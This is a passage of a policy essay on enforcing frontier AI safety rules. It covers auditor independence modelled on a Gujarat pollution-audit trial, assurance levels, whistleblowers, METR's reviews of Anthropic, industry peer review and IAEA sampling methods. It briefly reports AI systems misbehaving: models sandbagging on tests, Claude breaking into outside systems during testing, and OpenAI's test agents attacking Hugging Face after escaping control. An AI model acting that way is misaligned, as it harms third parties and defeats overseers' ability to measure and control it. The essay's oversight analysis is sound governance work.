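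In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000. Unlike Raalterwoold's fine for not reporting violations, this bonus gave auditors no reason to exaggerate them.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made backchecks at plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59 percent did. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where they would attract least attention, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings.

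Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut false reports by about 80 percent, to about 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution at the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in that group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the fall was in water pollution.

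The dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure notice or had their electricity disconnected in under 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for plants at over ten times the limit. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely.

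Doubling government inspections in Gujarat without changing incentives achieved less. Early results in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), show more citations but no statistically significant fall in pollution.

### Four changes tested as one

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, pay, backchecks and the bonus as a package, so how much each contributed is unknown. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked the readings. Backchecks would be less effective if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

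Some separate evidence supports the bonus. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new rules, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300 per plant. They warn that the effect could fade after the two years they studied, for example if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

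### Choosing and paying AI auditors

AI audits are now much like those under Gujarat's old system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that outside assessors generally work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Developers can strongly influence what the assessors examine, when, and what they publish. If the six companies that have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 also choose and pay them, they will create the same conflict of interest that spoiled the audits in Gujarat.

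A public body could instead accredit auditors and assign them to developers at random. Even with only three or four firms to choose from, a reputation for leniency would no longer win an auditor work. The assignments would have to be longer than in Gujarat, because an AI auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A three-year term without renewal would give the auditor that time, and the auditor would have no reason to please the developer in the hope of reappointment.

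Who pays an auditor matters even if the fee is fixed because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. For a parallel in a wealthier and more complex market, Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

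Other professions limit how much of a firm's annual fees can come from any one client, to 10 or 15 percent. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from the six companies would get almost 17 percent from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other clients.

A central pool would remove most of the difficulty. At $1 million per audit, the low end of the estimate for a moderately thorough audit, auditing all six companies would cost $6 million, far less than the $50 million a developer saved by skipping one test in the earlier example. The levy would have to be compulsory, because a developer that could withdraw its contribution could still pressure the auditors.

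### What a second team can re-measure

A backcheck works when a second team can measure the same thing again. AI is easier to recheck than pollution in one respect, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, while the water leaving a factory changes daily. A second team could run the auditor's tests on the same copy and compare the scores. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests, and to register their tests and criteria in advance so that they cannot adjust them to suit the results.

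But the copy has to match the model that customers or staff are using. A developer can change a model's behaviour without altering the model itself, by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool. A model may also deliberately underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. And two honest teams can get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. An enforcer should therefore treat a gap between an audit and a backcheck as a reason to investigate, not proof of dishonesty, or it will punish careful auditors for false alarms.

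Random backchecks are also better at catching repeated falsification than a single false claim. If a second team re-checks one claim in five, an auditor who falsifies ten claims has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20 percent for an auditor who falsifies one. In Gujarat the problem was habitual falsification, but in an AI audit one false statement about a dangerous capability could outweigh everything else in the report. The second team should therefore always re-check the few claims on which a release depends and sample the rest.

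Much of an AI audit consists of judgements about management and safety culture, which nobody can re-measure in this way. A regulator could test auditors on some of this work by planting a known fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With a developer's cooperation, a regulator could remove an approval from the records or alter a test log, then count how many audit teams found the fault. This would also give an estimate of the detection probability, which real audits rarely provide.

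### What an auditor loses by being wrong

In Gujarat, an auditor in the least accurate group earned a third less than one in the most accurate half. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their credentials. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. They also suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

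These penalties would discourage carelessness and mild flattery, but they are too small to prevent bribery. Suppose a false clean report is worth $50 million to a developer and has a 20 percent chance of exposure. By the reasoning behind the Raalterwoold fine, the auditor would have to stand to lose $250 million if exposed before it would refuse any bribe the developer would be willing to pay. A specialist firm that earns $1 million per audit has far less than that to lose.

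The enforcer therefore has to make the bribe hard to pay. The bribe is more likely to be a consulting contract or a well-paid job a year later than an openly corrupt payment, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for limits on auditors' other work for the companies they audit and for waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. A heavy penalty on the developer for concealment would also help, because the developer, unlike the auditor, can afford it.

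### Assurance levels

An honest auditor can still miss a lot. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing the model from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
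| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and records | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
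| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

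The levels matter for the enforcement ladder because AAL-1 auditors trust most of what the company tells them. Their audits could reveal a dangerous capability or a badly incomplete safety framework, but could not show that a developer had hidden nothing, so a clean AAL-1 report is a poor reason to grant good standing. An AAL-2 audit is much better suited to detecting skipped procedures, since the auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release rules. Only the two highest levels are designed to find concealment, the lapse that most needs a heavy penalty.

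The entries in the table are expert judgements, not measured detection rates. Many contributors to the proposal also work for AI assessment organisations, which would gain from a larger market for audits. Planting faults for auditors to find would show whether AAL-2 audits catch enough additional faults to justify their extra cost over AAL-1 audits.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the whole company. A developer's public chatbot might be well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. Or the public service might be secure while the model weights are stored on a poorly guarded server. They recommend examining the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and withdrawing a certificate automatically when the conditions behind it change. Otherwise, a narrow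 audit could produce a misleading certificate even if the auditor was honest and the developer did nothing improper.

### Few auditors, and the case for closeness

Few people can audit AI developers, and many of them own shares in those companies. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor from elsewhere. Large accounting or security firms could supply staff and procedures, and specialist groups could test the models.

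Backchecks are also harder to arrange in a small market, because if the same few firms audit and backcheck one another, each has a reason to be lenient with the others. The Gujarat trial avoided this by using engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial. Universities or government institutes could do the same for AI if they did not compete for the main audits. Higher fees may also attract more auditors over time. The Gujarat trial paid nearly twice the usual price, and more firms applied than the researchers could use.

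Having few auditors could have one advantage, because a prominent firm has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that this improves incentives but conclude from recent American experience that it does not reliably keep reports accurate without regulatory oversight.

Developers can reasonably object that only an auditor close to the company can understand its systems. Auditors in Gujarat spent about a day at a plant on each visit and took standard measurements, but an AI auditor has to learn how models, filters and internal tools work together. An outsider who has only three weeks may overlook a problem or accept a poor explanation of it.

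Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But the trial involved short visits and simple readings, so it provides little evidence about an auditor who has worked alongside a developer's engineers for three years.

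The objection is a good argument for long assignments and deep access, but it does little to justify letting developers choose or pay their auditors. A lead auditor could work inside a company for years, paid from the central pool, under an assignment the company could not end. The developer could still correct factual errors in a draft report, and Brundage and colleagues propose keeping its comments on file so that others can see what the auditor changed in response. Backchecks by people who have never worked with the developer would help reveal whether the auditor had become too trusting.

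## Employees, rival developers and outside evaluators as monitors

Even an honest auditor who spends years inside a company sees only part of what happens there. Employees, suppliers of computing power and rival developers each see different things. Adding them as monitors makes it more likely that somebody notices a breach, especially if they look at different evidence.

### The arithmetic of several monitors

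Suppose three monitors each have a 30 percent chance of detecting a breach. If they are independent, all three miss it 34 percent of the time (0.7³), so at least one detects it 66 percent of the time. But if all three read the same records from the developer, and any reader would spot a breach that appears in them, the chance of detection stays at 30 percent no matter how many monitors there are.

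Most real cases fall in between. If the records reveal half of all breaches and each monitor notices 60 percent of those, one monitor still detects 30 percent of all breaches. Three monitors together detect 47 percent, and even a hundred could not detect more than half.

Adding monitors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of three independent monitors has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing a compliant developer, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). The table applies these figures to the earlier example, in which a breach saves a developer $50 million and an honest member of a voluntary scheme gains $30 million a year before any mistaken fines.

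| Evidence needed for a finding | Breaches detected | False alarms | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine that keeps honest members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, working alone | 30% | 5% | $200 million | $600 million |
| Any one of three | 66% | 14% | $97 million | $210 million |
| Any two of three | 22% | 0.7% | $240 million | $4.1 billion |

Requiring two monitors to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses two-thirds of the breaches that at least one monitor noticed. An enforcer can catch many of the missed breaches by investigating whenever one monitor reports a breach, and imposing a penalty only if the investigation finds separate evidence.

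A second monitor can help before it reads anything, because preparing material for it can expose what the first monitor missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of model tests and found three of the four cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But METR depended on Anthropic to assemble the transcripts, so the two monitors lacked the independence on which the 66 percent figure depends.

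Victims of an attack, by contrast, are good witnesses who need nothing from the developer, but they can report a lapse only after it has harmed them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks.

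### Employees

Employees can see things no outsider can, such as the meeting where a manager decided to skip a test and the message explaining why. They are therefore the best source of evidence about what people knew, which distinguishes concealment from a clerical mistake. Many employees joined because they care about safety, but many also own shares that would lose value in a scandal, and reporting a breach can mean accusing a friend.

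A company can silence employees with contracts or the threat of dismissal. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. OpenAI had also asked staff to sign agreements, tied to their shares, not to criticise it, but later said it would release former employees from them. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, welcomed that change but warned that employees might still fear being fired and sued, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

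California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell the person who made a report, every month, what they have done about it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

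The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although an older California law protects other employees who report suspected illegality. The newer law protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, so it does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or a private evaluator.

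European Union rules are broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive may do little to help an engineer in San Francisco.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, then sketches three for AI developers. It lists whistleblower reports and protections as a way of checking compliance only in the regime that the government would enforce by law. Under a voluntary scheme, an employee would have to rely on whatever protection general law provides.

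### The OpenAI dismissals

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed safety employees Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

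The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given Wang this access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They write that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

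Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning humans can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice bad behaviour. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and board members and senior executives knew of the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

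Outsiders can't tell who is right, because a company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets but may also use a minor breach as a pretext. The letter concedes that OpenAI was still writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation during the work, which would have made it hard to know what was allowed.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from reporting, whichever account is true. If 20 employees know of a breach and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 percent. The researchers, who are not neutral witnesses, say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

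The case also exposes a gap in California's law. None of the three describes the disputed conduct as reporting a breach to the authorities, and METR is not one of the recipients the law lists. Lawmakers could extend the law's protection to employees who give information to an accredited auditor. Otherwise, a developer could invite auditors in and still punish the staff who were most open with them.

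### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

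Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's argument but gathered no evidence of their own. Even so, after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but a veto causes problems even if a company never uses it, because readers who see only the reviews a company allowed cannot know whether it blocked others.

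Anthropic had announced better terms five days earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors.

METR published two assessments under the new arrangement on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In this second assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.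 METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say that evidence had been redacted, but readers had to trust its judgement.

The second assessment shows how much access an evaluator in this position has to lose. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent more than eleven weeks at the company and interviewed its staff about 15 times. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It can afford this because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August announcement.

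But METR can't do this work without access, which Anthropic controls. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research, and that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Evaluators would need a right of entry that the developer cannot withdraw, like the one nuclear inspectors have by treaty. Paying them from a central pool would not solve these problems.

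An evaluator with no power to punish can still get some results. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in a broader pilot assessment that began in February, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator that assesses several companies can learn what is normal and notice when one is doing worse than the rest, but participation was voluntary and xAI did not take part.

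### Suppliers of computing power

Many developers rent some of their computers from cloud companies, which keep records for billing. Without looking at the customer's data, a cloud company can see how many chips the customer used, for how long, and often how much data passed between them. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, whereas public use of a model rises and falls with the time of day.

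These records give a rough estimate of the size of a training run. If a developer uses 100,000 chips for 30 days, and each runs at 40 percent of its capacity of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total is about 10²⁶ calculations. California's law counts a model trained with more than that as a frontier model. A supplier could therefore help detect an undeclared training run or a breach of a freeze on new models. The developer cannot delete the supplier's records, so they are much more independent evidence than a second reading of its own files.

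A supplier could learn little about most other lapses from usage records. Safety tests use too little computing power to stand out, so the supplier would not notice if a developer skipped one. It also could not tell whether a training run was for safety research or a more capable model. METR was going to examine this kind of question at Anthropic, but the company dropped the check.

Suppliers also have good reasons not to report developers. A frontier developer is a very large customer, its contract usually promises confidentiality, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in developers that rent computers from them. A developer can also split a training run between suppliers, or build its own data centres as Google, Meta and xAI have. An enforcer would therefore need to require both suppliers and developers that own their machines to report very large training runs.

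### Peer review among reactor operators

Competitors have the technical knowledge to judge one another, and two American industries have tried to use it. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any one plant could end the whole industry.

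Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators visited each plant roughly every two years, watched people at work and gave the plant a grade. INPO did not publish the grades but revealed them to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where those whose plants had poor grades had to face their peers. The industry's insurer also charged higher premiums for plants with poor grades. If an operator still failed to improve, the NRC could close its plant.

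The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO relied on the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when the regulator had already shown that it could close a plant.

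Reactor safety improved a lot in the 1980s, and emergency shutdowns fell by more than half. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed. Peer reviewers can also miss serious problems, as INPO's did with the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

### Responsible Care

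The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and relations with the public. They assessed their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association expelled none of them for failing to comply.

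Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions data that plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership to look responsible without improving, because they faced no penalty for falling behind.

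In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that the programme raised pollution, by about 16 percent, but that it cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI developers might cooperate well to prevent the theft of their model weights, which hurts them directly, but much less well to reduce risks to the public.

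Sanctions explain only part of the difference between the two industries. INPO could inspect plants itself, and operators had reason to fear their insurer and regulator. But INPO also had only a few dozen companies to watch, and most had a monopoly in their own territory, so one operator could teach another to run a reactor safely without losing customers to it. AI developers are similarly few, but they compete far more fiercely.

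Mitch and colleagues reach a similar judgement about a possible certification scheme run by AI developers themselves. Of the three regimes they designed, they expect this one to give developers the weakest incentives to take part. They also expect its standards to be more lenient, although developers might follow rules more sincerely if they had written them. Even its strongest sanctions, public disclosure and loss of the certificate, would have little effect if customers didn't care about certification.

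### Exposure, silence and false accusations

AI developers can test one another's released models and hear about one another's practices from staff they hire away. They would probably expose a rival when the evidence is public and they do not share the fault. For example, if a rival's new model gives instructions for making a weapon, a competitor could demonstrate this in an afternoon and might win customers by doing so.

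Companies are less likely to report each other when they all have something to hide. Suppose a developer would gain $30 million by exposing a rival's skipped test, but sees a 50 percent chance that the rival would retaliate by revealing one of the developer's own lapses, which would cost the developer $100 million. The expected loss of $50 million outweighs the gain, so the developer says nothing. With only six companies, each would know who had reported it.

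An enforcer could break this silence the way competition authorities break up cartels, by giving the first company to come forward immunity or a large discount on the penalties for its own similar breaches. As with self-reporting, the discount would also have to protect the company's good standing.

If the public blames every AI developer for one company's accident, rivals have a reason to press that company to improve, but also a reason to do it privately so that the public doesn't find out. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations kept its findings secret, which probably made plant operators more candid, and this was tolerable because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected the same plants. Without a strong regulator, a similar body for AI developers could easily become a way to control what the public learns about safety problems.

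False accusations are a greater danger when a release is imminent, because even a short investigation could erase a competitor's lead. If a compliant developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of falsely accusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one false accusation that year is about 23 percent. The chance may be higher if rivals have a motive to exaggerate. An enforcer should therefore treat a rival's report as a tip, check it quickly and confidentially, and penalise accusers who knowingly lie. It should not delay a release solely because of a rival's report unless the alleged harm would be irreversible.

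### What competition law allows

American competition law generally protects a company that reports a rival to the government, even if it hopes to hurt that rival, unless the complaint is a sham. Developers can usually also share information with each other about security threats or testing methods, provided they do not exchange prices or release plans while doing so.

Punishing one another is legally much riskier for developers. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that ran its own tribunals, fined its members and organised a boycott of shops selling copied designs. The court held that the boycott was unjustified even if copying was wrongful. AI developers that agreed to boycott a careless rival could face the same objection.

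Companies also cannot defend an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defense from a society of professional engineers, which had claimed that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A pact to delay new models until everyone had finished testing might therefore be unlawful, even if its members were sincere. Developers would face less legal risk if a law or regulator required the delay.

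Companies can use even an ordinary standards body against their competitors. Makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring once packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable. An AI standards body would need rules to stop one or two developers from outvoting the rest, and the people who decide whether a developer has committed a breach should not work for its competitors.

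## How nuclear inspectors detect a violation

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a legal right of entry, whereas METR could work inside Anthropic only as long as the company allowed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and obliges every other member to accept safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

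Safeguards start when a state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. The IAEA checks the declaration, and inspectors then look for anything the state left out. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) sets three aims for a state with a full agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, secret production at a declared plant, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country.

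The rules come from two model texts. INFCIRC/153, from 1972, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but for two decades inspectors concentrated on declared plants. After hidden nuclear work was discovered in Iraq and elsewhere, the IAEA's board approved INFCIRC/540, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. According to the IAEA, states that accept it must declare all their nuclear fuel activities and give inspectors wider access. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

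In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its regular safeguards budget is roughly €160 million a year, or a little over €50,000 per field verification, including laboratory and office work.

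### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors have to decide how much missing nuclear material matters. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into bomb components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
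|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235.

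Conversion times guide how often inspectors visit. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these times rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built its secret workshops, tested its processes and assembled the rest of the bomb. The IAEA (2026) reports reminding Iran that its goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, but a fully prepared state could have finished the metal components by then.

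Critics also dispute the significant quantities. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the physicist Thomas Cochran has long argued that a skilled designer would need far less. The significant quantity is a convention that inspectors can plan around, much like the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in California's AI law.

A stolen AI model leaves inspectors even less time, because a thief who has copied the weights can run the model the same day. Monthly inspections would be useless against theft. An undeclared training run gives inspectors longer. The run in the earlier example took a month on 100,000 chips, so weekly checks might catch a run like it before there was a complete model to misuse.

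### Material accounts

A plant that handles nuclear material in bulk keeps an account of it. The opening stock, plus arrivals, minus departures, gives the amount that should be there. The operator then measures what is there, and the difference is called material unaccounted for. Because measurements are imperfect, some material usually appears to be missing or in excess even when nobody has diverted any. Inspectors estimate the likely size of the measurement error and investigate a shortfall larger than it is likely to explain. They generally set the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm is about 1 percent.

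Checking for missing plutonium works much better at small plants. Suppose one plant handles 200 kg of plutonium a year and another handles 800 kg, and the standard deviation of the measurement error is 1 percent of the total at each, or 2 kg and 8 kg. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors investigate a shortfall above 4.7 kg at the small plant and 18.6 kg at the large one. Removing 8 kg would then have a 95 percent chance of triggering an alarm at the small plant and 9 percent at the large one.

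A thief can hide a theft within measurement error and leave the records accurate, or falsify the records so that the account balances. Inspectors can discover the falsification only if they measure the containers themselves.

### The sampling formula

A store may hold more containers than inspectors have time to measure, so they check a random sample. The IAEA calculates its size as

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

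rounded up, where N is the number of items, D is the number falsified and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. To find D, inspectors divide the amount they are worried about by the average content of an item. If each container holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, a thief has to empty ten of them to collect 8 kg. In a store of 100 such containers, inspectors who accept a 10 percent chance of missing the theft must check 21. But if the store has only ten containers, each holding 8 kg, the thief needs to empty just one, and inspectors must check nine.

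The IAEA commonly uses target detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent.

| Items | Falsified | Checks for 20% | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends mostly on the share of items that a cheat has to falsify, and very little on the size of the store. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified item when they check it. If their instruments detect only half of the falsified items, checking nine containers out of ten gives a 45 percent chance of detection instead of 90 percent.

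Frontier AI resembles the store with ten containers. Suppose six developers each carry out four large training runs a year, and one of the 24 runs breaks the rules. Inspectors must examine 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of selecting the one that does, so they might as well examine all 24.

Sampling is useful again within a data centre. A developer that disguised a secret training run as ordinary customer traffic, using 100 of its 1,000 racks of computers for 30 days, would have to falsify 3,000 of the 30,000 daily records. Inspectors who checked 24 records at random would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one false one. A regulator should therefore sample records that a cheat would have to falsify in bulk.

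### Seals, cameras and dust

Measuring a container takes time, so inspectors try to do it only once. They close the container with a seal that shows any tampering and point a camera at the storage area. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can usually rely on the earlier measurement. Some instruments run unattended and send encrypted data to the agency. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, digital cameras and unattended instruments were available more than 99.9 percent of the time between July 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, it had also authorised deep-learning software to review camera images at seven sites in Canada.

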